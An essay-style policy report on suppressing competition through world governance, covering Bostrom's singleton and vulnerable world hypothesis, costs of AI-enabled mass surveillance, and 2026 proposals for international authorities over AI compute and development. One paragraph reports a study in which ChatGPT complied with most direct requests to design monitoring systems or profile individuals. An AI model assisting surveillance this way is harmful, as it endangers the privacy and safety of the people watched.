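The nuclear order suppresses competition among the roughly 180 countries without the bomb, but only regulates it among the nine that have it. The German princes similarly disarmed the knights and kept their own armies. As with the princes, the strongest members do much of the enforcing, sometimes without asking the United Nations. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran.

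Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which also benefits countries without the bomb. But 80 years is too short a record to show that this restraint will last, and the same is true of the long peace between great powers. The fear of nuclear war may have helped to prevent a third world war, but the nuclear states have fought many wars against countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

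Countries that give up the bomb also have no sovereign to protect them. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to hand over the Soviet warheads on its territory, though it had never fully controlled them, and the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. The United States and Britain sent weapons and money, but did not send troops to fight a nuclear power.

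## Bostrom's singleton and the proposal for global surveillance

Ukraine could not appeal to a world authority when Russia invaded, because no one has power over the strongest states. In *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word singleton for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. In 2019 he argued that people might need such an authority, along with constant surveillance of everyone on Earth, to survive their own inventions.

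### What counts as a singleton

A singleton can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. The United Nations can do neither.

This definition leaves open who rules and how well. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist would all qualify. A singleton could also do without a government. Bostrom imagines a moral code that tells people to favor others who follow it. Once enough people follow the code and can detect cheats, everyone else does better by joining. This is closer to the way bees in a hive police one another than to a Leviathan. Bostrom had already written in a 1998 mailing-list message that a singleton could contain many independent minds.

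Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually, though his reasons differ from Wendt's for expecting a world state. People have moved from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation-states and international organizations, and this trend would end in a single authority if it continued. One group might also gain a decisive lead in a technology such as AI and stop everyone else from catching up. Or people might come to want a singleton because it could end arms races, perhaps after a catastrophe, since the League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars. The trend is the weakest of these reasons. The United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193, mostly because empires broke up, and it still can't compel a great power to do anything.

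### The urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and gray ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

His main example is "easy nukes," a scenario in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. A real atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. In the scenario, governments might close physics departments and confiscate glass, but the method would still get out, and some people would use it.

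The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition." By devastation he means killing at least 15% of the world's people, or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. The default condition has three parts:

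- States can't watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone wants banned.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have very different motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual," would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

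Nuclear weapons that were easy to make would extend Hobbes's argument about equality to the whole world, because even the weakest person could destroy a city. Nautilus makes the same connection, pointing out that states can't act as referees if anyone anywhere can attack anyone else.

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | Example | Who does the damage | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
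| 1 | Easy nukes | A few malicious people among billions | Preventive policing in every state |
| 2a | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | A few powerful states | Global governance |
| 2b | Global warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C | Great numbers of people, each doing a little harm | Global governance |
| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Researchers who mean well | More caution, which might not be enough |

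Bostrom counts a race to build superintelligent AI as a possible case of type 2a. The leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing its lead to a less careful competitor.

### Why punishment would not be enough

In the game of attack, the fine F deters only people who mind paying it. It doesn't deter someone willing to die for the chance to destroy a city, so the police have to stop him beforehand. If one person in a million were like this, and each could destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 of them in the world. Police who caught 99% would still miss 80.

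Making people less destructive would help only a little. Suppose devastating civilization takes somewhere between one and a million people willing to do it, with each tenfold range equally likely. If 1,000 such people exist, there are enough of them to devastate civilization in half the cases. Halving their number to 500 lowers this to 45%, which reduces the risk by a tenth, in line with Bostrom's own estimate of 5 or 10%. He also rejects halting all technological development, which he considers unrealistic and a catastrophe in itself.

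This leaves preventive policing within states and global governance, and neither can replace the other. A government that sees everything its citizens do can stop a lone bomber, but that surveillance won't stop the government from launching a first strike. Strong control at home may even make wars worse, since the bloodiest ones depended on states that were good at taxing and conscripting people. A world authority that banned first-strike weapons would not detect someone building a bomb at home. Some dangers would require both, because if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single state that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone.

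### A camera around every neck

Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with a thought experiment, the "High-tech Panopticon," named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is watching. In the scenario, which uses deliberately Orwellian names, everyone wears a "freedom tag," a necklace with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the video and sound in real time and alerts a "patriot monitoring station" if it detects something suspicious. An officer there views the feed and can question the wearer or send the police or a drone. People may take off the tag only where other sensors can watch them. The software blurs intimate body parts, and software and human supervisors monitor the officers for abuse.

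Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output if the system cost about $140 per person a year. The $140 is an assumption about future prices rather than an estimate for a real design. For eight billion people, the total would be about $1.1 trillion a year, though governments might offset some of that by spending less on police, courts and prisons. Reviewing false alarms would be a large part of the work. If the software wrongly flagged each person once every ten years, officers would have to review over two million feeds a day.

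Bostrom warns that a despot could use such a system to prevent rebellion, and that a majority could use it to impose its views on everyone. People who know they are always on record might also stop saying anything unusual. Even if governments built the system and left it switched off, they would risk what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism." To reduce this risk, he suggests that several independent bodies should have to agree before the system can operate, and that each official should see only what the job requires. But each of those bodies would then have a veto, which could cause the kind of delay Baruch feared.

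Bostrom claims only that the possibility of black balls is one reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, and he leaves open whether it outweighs the reasons against. After a reader objected to how *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical essay, described Bostrom's plan, the essayist conceded this point. But Bostrom does argue against waiting for a black ball to appear, because a surveillance system would take many years to build and a dangerous discovery could spread within hours or days.

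### What surveillance costs in 2026

Governments already had far more footage and data than their staff could look through, and AI can now do much of that work. *I want the deal that the US government got* quotes a court brief in which employees of OpenAI and Google say that the United States had about 70 million surveillance cameras in 2018 and that the devices and data needed for mass surveillance already exist.

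The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, estimated the cost of such surveillance. He assumed 100 million American cameras, each supplying one image every ten seconds, and a price of $0.10 per million tokens, the small units in which AI models process data. At 1,000 tokens per image, this comes to about $30 billion a year. Patel expects the cost to fall tenfold each year, to $3 billion and then $300 million.

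On the same figures, interpreting the images from the camera in Bostrom's necklace would cost roughly $315 a year, just over twice his figure of $140. A tenfold fall in price would reduce this to about $32. But this assumes one image every ten seconds, which misses a lot, and interpreting one every second would cost ten times as much. None of these figures include the devices, the networks or the officers.

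Patel also says American law gives no constitutional protection to data held by banks, phone companies and internet providers. This is slightly overstated. Since 2018, the Supreme Court has generally required a warrant for long-term phone location records.

AI has also made it easier to find out who wrote something online. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) concludes that people should no longer expect a pseudonym to protect them, and that identifying someone is now much easier than preventing it. The researchers could check their matches only for people who had revealed their identities somewhere, and people who hide more carefully may be harder to find. In 2005 Bostrom thought that cryptography might make some kinds of singleton harder to create. Encryption still protects private messages but can't hide the details people reveal in public posts.

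Designing a surveillance system also takes less expertise than it used to. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), researchers asked ChatGPT directly for help with surveillance 55 times, and it complied 33 times. It often answered requests to design monitoring systems, write their code or profile individuals as if they were routine technical questions. Large states can hire engineers for this work, so the help probably matters more to small governments, companies and individuals.

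### Rulers who need fewer helpers

Hobbes's sovereign gets his strength from his subjects, who can withhold it. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 employees and 180,000 informers, or roughly one employee or informer for every 60 people. Yet when some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig that October, the security forces did not shoot, and the government fell within weeks.

*Liberty by Design* argues that automation could remove this restraint. Most soldiers would refuse to fire on civilians, which limits what a commander can do with an army, but automated forces would obey. A ruler would still need people to build and repair the machines, but he would need far fewer of these workers than East Germany had informers, so he could pay them well and watch them closely.

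The companies that make the AI can also refuse. In early 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, would not let the American military use them for mass surveillance (WBUR, 2026). *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (Nazzaro, 2026) reports that the company lost its government contract and went to court over its designation as a national security threat. Such a refusal can be expensive for the company without stopping the government, which can turn to a competitor or run a model whose weights anyone can download.

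Olson's stationary bandit protects a village because he lives off its harvest. A ruler would lose that reason to protect his subjects if machines also did most of the work. Bostrom considers the possibility that such a ruler might kill much of the population, but he thinks the same machines would usually weaken the motive, because an AI police force could control people without killing them and an automated economy could support them cheaply.

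### Tyranny without an outside

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that uniting the world against a catastrophe could be more dangerous than the catastrophe. In his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), he asks why the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century did not last longer. Nazi Germany lost a war, but the Soviet Union and Maoist China changed when new leaders were less willing than Stalin and Mao to rule by terror. Officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A government can hide the outside world from its officials, but then it falls behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals to fall behind and no freer countries for its officials to see.

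Caplan gives a 5% chance that such a government will emerge within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. His estimate is 0.1% if the number of countries doesn't fall and 25% if it falls to one. These are guesses based on very few cases. He later wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility.

Caplan did not think better surveillance would help totalitarian governments last. He argued that they could already control the public by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and that the real threat came from secret skeptics within the ruling party. AI weakens this argument because a program that reads everyone's messages could search for doubters among officials too. However, people can learn to keep their doubts to themselves. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* takes the possibility of lasting totalitarianism seriously, but considers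 it less likely than some other global catastrophes.

Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin democratically, and that the danger was what it could become. His reply seems right, but it applies only if people can choose whether to unite. If one country or company could seize control of the world with AI, refusing to unite would not prevent a tyranny. Caplan doubted in 2008 that anyone could keep such a technology to themselves for long enough.

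Even a well-meaning world government could make a mistake that nobody outside it could correct. Bostrom agrees that a badly governed country today may lose people to its neighbors, copy them or be conquered by them, and that none of this could happen to a singleton. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* emphasizes that a world government's subjects could not leave. Unlike a leader of foragers, it would not have to persuade them to stay. Bostrom answers that a good singleton could preserve many different societies within it, but a bad one would have strong reasons not to.

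Caplan adds that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A world government that turned totalitarian could therefore be worse at noticing the dangers it was set up to prevent.

### Whether a black ball exists

Nobody has shown that the urn contains a black ball. Bostrom calls this an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it doesn't. Civilization's survival so far doesn't settle the question, because even if each of the last 100 major inventions had carried a 1% risk of destroying civilization, there would still have been a 37% chance of surviving them all.

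The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that invention is not a random draw, because new technologies build on older ones. Researchers could therefore map where the dangerous ones are likely to be and avoid them, but the map could also lead the people Bostrom worries about to those technologies. Ćirković also argues that totalitarian rule creates some of these people, so surveillance could add to the threat it is meant to prevent. This is plausible, but his main example is a character in a science fiction novel.

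Governments can guard against particular dangers without watching everyone. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that fewer people would need their own synthesis machines. Laboratories could check the backgrounds of staff who handle dangerous germs, and funders could favor protective work such as detecting outbreaks early. States have also solved some global problems by treaty, as when they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

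Bostrom considers such measures a sensible start but too narrow to stop a black ball that nobody expects. They are much easier to justify than the panopticon, because people can identify the danger and the limits of the monitoring in advance. They work best when the dangerous activity depends on something scarce that inspectors can find, such as enriched uranium for bombs or advanced chips for the largest AI systems.

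## Proposals for an international authority over AI

Advanced chips are scarce enough for inspectors to count, so most detailed plans for an international authority start with compute, the chips and processing time used to train and run AI systems. In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted an early version, a treaty that would have banned training any system with more than an agreed amount of compute. Later proposals differ over whether the authority should prevent the development of the most capable AI, build it, or set standards for the companies that build it.

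Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, propose stopping superintelligence from being built too soon (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). The philosopher William MacAskill proposes that a single international project build artificial general intelligence, or AGI (*What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, Forethought, 2026). OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, backed a standards body in May 2026.

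| | Halt | Joint project | Standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior force | The American and Chinese militaries | The United States, partly restrained by its partners | None of its own |
| Monopoly | Members alone may own AI chips in quantity, and nobody may build superintelligence | Training the most capable AI | None |
| Detecting cheats | Chip registers, inspectors, spies and whistleblowers | Oversight of large training runs, with few details | Not specified |
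| Gains for members | Chips, existing AI, and protection from other countries' superintelligence | Profits, votes and chips | Access to leading models |
| Outsiders | No chips, and possible attack if they try to build superintelligence | Some benefits if they stop training, otherwise no AI trade | Presumably less access |

### A halt led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction justifies a halt, perhaps for decades, until researchers know how to build such a system safely. The halt would have to cover every country. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. If only those two countries stopped, developers elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years.

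The draft limits training, in which computers adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual calculations. Anyone could use up to 10^22 FLOP without approval. Between 10^22 and 10^24, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the training in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Training above 10^24 would be illegal. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10^24, so companies had already exceeded the proposed cap. People could keep using older models but could not retrain them with more than 10^23 FLOP.

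Members would have 120 days to declare every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and open it to inspectors. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so the owner of a small undeclared cluster could not easily break the ban. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data center. This looks feasible because very few companies can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

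A cap on compute would gradually stop working if researchers kept finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, training that takes 16 H100s two years now would take them 27 days three years from now. The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and restricts work on faster AI chips. Members could not fund, publish or teach banned research, though work on particular uses such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work. The leading companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, and Scher and colleagues think a few hundred of them matter most.

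An executive council would run the agreement. It would start with only two members, the United States and China, and each could veto any decision. A technical body would work out the details. In an emergency, its director-general could change the limits immediately for up to 30 days. Other countries could join the agreement but would have no vote, even on amendments.

If one member accused another of cheating, the accused would have five days to explain. The council could then order an inspection, demand that the violator hand over hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centers. The attacker would not need the council's permission, though the council would review the attack afterward. The other members would promise not to retaliate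 if the attack met the agreement's conditions. A country could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters first, and it could still be attacked.

This arrangement is close to a Leviathan for most of the world, because the United States and China together could overpower almost any other country. But there is no superior force to restrain the two of them. Inspections need the consent of both, so either could block inspections of its own sites. Baruch hoped to solve this problem in 1946 by removing the veto. If one country caught the other cheating, it could withdraw from the agreement or attack a nuclear-armed rival. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely heavily on their own intelligence agencies, which might warn a government that its rival was cheating but could not make the rival stop.

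### One project with a monopoly

MacAskill models his proposed project on Intelsat, a consortium founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, in which the United States at first held most of the votes. The project would build AGI, which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can, and then superintelligence. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with each other, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chip production.

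The project would hire one or more existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise manage. Members would agree not to train anything above 10^27 FLOP without the project's permission, a cap a thousand times higher than the one Scher and colleagues propose. MacAskill accepts that this would probably bring AGI sooner, but he thinks the extra control is worth it because a developer with no close rival can stop without being overtaken. Even a pause of a few months could be very valuable once AI systems start to improve themselves quickly.

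A monopoly on superintelligence could also let one country rule the world, so MacAskill adds safeguards against the United States doing so. Half of the data centers would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and divide them among the founders. Six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

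Under MacAskill's draft treaty, the United States might be able to make even major decisions alone. It would hold 52% of the shares, enough to decide ordinary questions by itself, but major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes. The other founders would hold 15%, and 10% would be set aside for countries that follow the rules. Companies and other countries could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes. If companies bought all of it, the United States would have 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%, just over two thirds. MacAskill's summary of the plan also requires two thirds of the founders to agree, which would prevent the United States from deciding alone, but the draft treaty omits that condition.

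The technical safeguards could also fail. With ordinary encryption, the project would have to decrypt a model to run it, so the weights would be least secure when the model was in use. Half the data centers would be in the United States, where American forces could seize them and try to disable the kill switches. The partners would have to notice in time and be willing to shut down a project they had spent heavily on.

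Countries outside the project would get a small share of its profits and cheap access to some of its models if they stopped training the most powerful systems themselves. The members would also promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. China could join later, but not as a founder, because MacAskill assumes the United States would not accept it as one. He admits that leaving China out could lead to a race or a conflict.

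MacAskill calls the details of his proposal "almost certainly off-base" and worries that the project could be slow, incompetent or too powerful compared with well-regulated private companies. He thinks it is more likely to happen if American leaders come to expect an explosive leap in AI, but he thinks they probably won't.

### What OpenAI said about China

OpenAI's proposal is much less developed. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), a reprinted news agency story, attributes it to Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs. Lehane was talking to reporters on May 13, 2026, hours before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing. When asked about the summit, he said the United States could use its lead in AI to build something global, and that countries "including China" might take part.

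Lehane said the body could resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency. One way to create it would be to link the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the US Commerce Department, with the AI safety institutes that other countries were setting up. The story mentions no inspections of companies and no penalties. It also notes that White House officials had earlier indicated they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

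In June 2026, AI executives met heads of government at the G7 summit in France and discussed an international forum that the United States might lead, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). On July 1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in the *Financial Times* that the forum would set standards, analyze risks, and make AI available to countries and companies that followed the rules. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes him saying it could guard against "commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing."

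By the middle of July, the plan no longer mentioned China. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, called for an American-led framework built on "democratic values". This was closer to OpenAI's older position, which Altman gave in Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), where he wanted an American-led coalition to ensure that a democratic vision for AI prevailed over an authoritarian one. The evidence that the proposal includes China is therefore mainly one spoken answer, which is not enough to treat it as settled company policy.

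The forum's main reward would be access to American models, which the American government can withdraw for its own reasons. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's most powerful models, and the company briefly had to withdraw them. The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026) reports that the ban added to fears of tight American control over the technology. Countries that lose access can turn to China, which offers models that anyone can download. Analysts at Brookings, an American think tank, thought the G7 should accept the companies' offer to help set standards but make those standards enforceable.

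### Could anyone hide a training run?

Inspectors can see a uranium plant from outside, but it is much harder to tell what a data center is computing. Scher and colleagues reply that the largest data centers are easy to find because of their size and electricity use. They think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

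A cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, and could train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 in five weeks. So the draft bans training that a government might be able to hide. One such run would not produce superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues set the cap low partly to leave a margin for such cheating and for progress they can't stop. MacAskill's cap would be much easier to police, because reaching 10^27 FLOP in four months takes about 100,000 H100s, which would be hard to hide. But his cap also lets countries outside the project build far more powerful systems without breaking any rule.

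Some of the draft's assumptions were already doubtful by December 2026. Scher and colleagues focused on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to speed up AI research much just by running. They warned that if models that could do this were built, inspectors would also have to check how people used them, which is harder and more intrusive. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the leading companies' code and doing a growing share of their research. A halt that began now would need those extra checks, and the draft has little detail on how they would work.

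Scher and colleagues also accept that a new method could undermine the scheme. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the computation needed for training by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size, which might come with little warning, would let 16 H100s do in about 100 days what now takes them two years. The ban on research is meant to prevent such discoveries, but a few people with ordinary computers can make them, and inspectors would find it much harder to watch those people than a data center.

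### Power and delay

An authority that tracks chips and researchers could become oppressive. Scher and colleagues admit this but think the alternative is worse, because if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys the company's orders, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology ever made. They suggest keeping the authority's powers narrow and its work transparent. Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, governments would gain new powers over science long before there was a danger to justify them.

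The halt would also give two governments control over everyone else's AI. A small country could not vote on the rules, and it would lose its chips if it left. MacAskill's project has a milder form of this weakness, because its partners would have kill switches and a share of the encrypted weights.

Another objection is that a halt would delay cures and other benefits. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement would give up useful AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They would let people keep using existing models, and the technical body could exempt medical technology or self-driving cars from the training cap. They say a shorter pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough. The disagreement is mostly about the size of the risk, since a delay of decades is much easier to defend if the chance of extinction is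 10% than if it is one in 10,000.

They also say that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They suggest building up to it in stages, starting with modest steps such as sharing the locations of large data centers and setting up AI hotlines between the American and Chinese governments.

### Where governments stood in December 2026

The two governments have agreed in writing to something like the hotline. Each published its own text after Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The quoted passages are almost identical, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence," President Trump's preferred name for AI. Both establish a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Neither passage limits what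 anyone may build or gives anyone the right to inspect.

This agreement took several months. The leaders had agreed in May to hold a dialogue, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (Xinhua, 2026). In September, officials meeting in New York proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists mistrust and competition among the remaining obstacles. During the Washington visit, Xi said the two countries compete in AI but have even more reason to cooperate, according to *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (People's Daily, 2026).

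Officials' statements are the main source on the outcome of the next meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. Later in the same interview, he said the two sides had agreed that "no major military operation" should start without a human. The second version is much narrower, because it could allow AI to choose individual targets once an operation had begun.

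Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in control of military AI. China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control," and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work. A promise to keep humans involved would be hard to verify, because an inspector would have to know whether a person or an AI had made a decision inside a military headquarters.

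Trump's own position is unclear. In September, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described American officials discussing guardrails with China while Trump rejected them in public. By early November Trump was saying "I don't mind guardrails," provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, 2026).

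These statements are consistent if "guardrails" means promises between governments and "regulation" means binding rules for companies. But the halt Scher and colleagues propose and MacAskill's project would both need binding rules for companies, because a cap on training would apply to OpenAI and Anthropic as much as to DeepSeek. A voluntary standards body would fit Trump's position better, though he has not endorsed one that includes China.

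The United States has been more openly hostile to United Nations control. At the Security Council in September 2025, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI." The General Assembly had created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI a month earlier, but neither can give orders to a government or a company. China says it wants the United Nations to play a central role, and in 2025 it also proposed a new world organization for AI, based in Shanghai. In July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. So any authority led by the United States may face a rival group before it begins work.

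Neither government has slowed the competition for compute. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said America's lead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, and that competition had nothing to do with the agreement on military AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they are expected to deal with tariffs.

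## What the cases share and whether AI developers fit the pattern

The ten cases in the table run from bands without a ruler to states with nuclear weapons. Most of the arrangements reduced some kind of violence, and most later broke down or pushed the fighting somewhere else.

| Case | Who suppressed competition | Means | Who gained | Effect on violence | What undid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
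| Forager bands | Coalitions of men | Ridicule, moving away, killing | Mostly adult men | Few lasting bullies, but homicide still common | Wealth that keeps, nowhere to move |
| Medieval Iceland | Kin, chieftains, arbitrators | Revenge, lawsuits, fines | Chieftains and richer farmers | Most disputes ended in settlements | A few men gained nearly all the chieftaincies |
| Enga | Clans, then village courts | Compensation | Clans as a whole | Deaths per war fell from 19 to 5 | Guns, elections, mining money |
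| Eastern Congo | Armed groups | Guards, courts, taxes | The groups and some villages | Fewer attacks in some villages | An army offensive |
| Ancient Middle East | Kings | Laws, courts, paid soldiers | Rulers and merchants | Injuries peaked with the first cities, then fell | Unclear |
| Andes | The Inca and earlier states | Conquest | Mostly rulers | Fewer injuries under the Inca, but almost no average effect of states | State collapse, Spanish conquest |
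| Steppe-frontier empires | Emperors | Cavalry, officials, shared religions | Rulers and warriors | Not measured | Civil wars |
| Nobles in Europe and Japan | Kings, princes, shoguns | Armies, courts, offices | Rulers and loyal nobles | Private war ended, foreign war often grew | In Japan, lords who had kept their armies |
| Western Europe, 1600–1800 | Courts | Punishment in place of revenge | Most people | Homicide fell from about 11 to 3 per 100,000 | Political crises, for a time |
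| Nuclear order | Nuclear states and inspectors | Inspection, alliances, deterrence | Mostly nuclear states | No nuclear attacks since 1945, but other wars | Treaty limits on the largest arsenals lapsed in 2026 |

Peace tended to last where the enforcer was stronger than the fighters and could see what they were doing. It helped if the enforcer profited from the peace, had rivals of its own, and gave the fighters something in place of what they lost. These cases are not a random sample, and few meet every condition. The conditions are therefore more useful for finding weak points in a plan for governing AI developers than for predicting whether it would work.

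### Who could force the developers to stop

Any large state can overpower an AI company by taking its chips or closing its data centers, and no company has soldiers to stop it. The American government has mostly preferred not to use this power. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Similarly, the English Crown kept licensing lords to hold armed followers because it needed those followers for its wars.

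No authority stands above the United States and China, though the United States has far more chips. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts its advantage in compute at about nine to one and argues that it can therefore risk slowing down. As AI improves, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and workers, so one with a large lead in chips could catch up quickly if it had to. The American lead in models is much smaller. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

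If Parrack is right, the United States could carry more of the burden of restraint, as the strongest members do in Frank's model of policing. But American inspectors still could not enter a Chinese data center that China wanted to keep closed, however many chips the United States had.

### What an inspector could see

In eastern Congo, armed men could tax coltan at a roadblock because it was bulky, while gold miners could hide what they found. Large clusters of chips are likewise harder to hide than new training methods.

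An auditor can also check how a company uses its chips, if the company grants access. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute among research, customers and other uses, and that an independent auditor verify the figures.

As training methods improve, the number of chips a developer has will become a poorer guide to what it can build. If the computation needed to train a given model falls by two-thirds each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cited, a training run that now takes 10,000 chips would take 1,000 in about two years and 100 in about four. A cluster of 10,000 chips is easy to find, but an intelligence agency would struggle to find one of 100.

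Progress may already be faster than that. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If training efficiency also improved twice as fast, the gains would compound to ninefold a year, and the run would shrink from 10,000 chips to about 100 in two years instead of four.

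OpenAI's own data also suggest that its models' text prediction has improved much faster over the past year or so. The evidence is a graph of prediction errors released by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and described in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). Running a model of a given ability has also become much cheaper, so inspectors who only count large training runs would miss much of what people can do with existing models.

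The leading companies will probably keep needing enormous data centers, so an authority could monitor them for a long time. It would have more trouble monitoring less advanced developers, because a capability that requires a huge cluster this year will require a much smaller one later.

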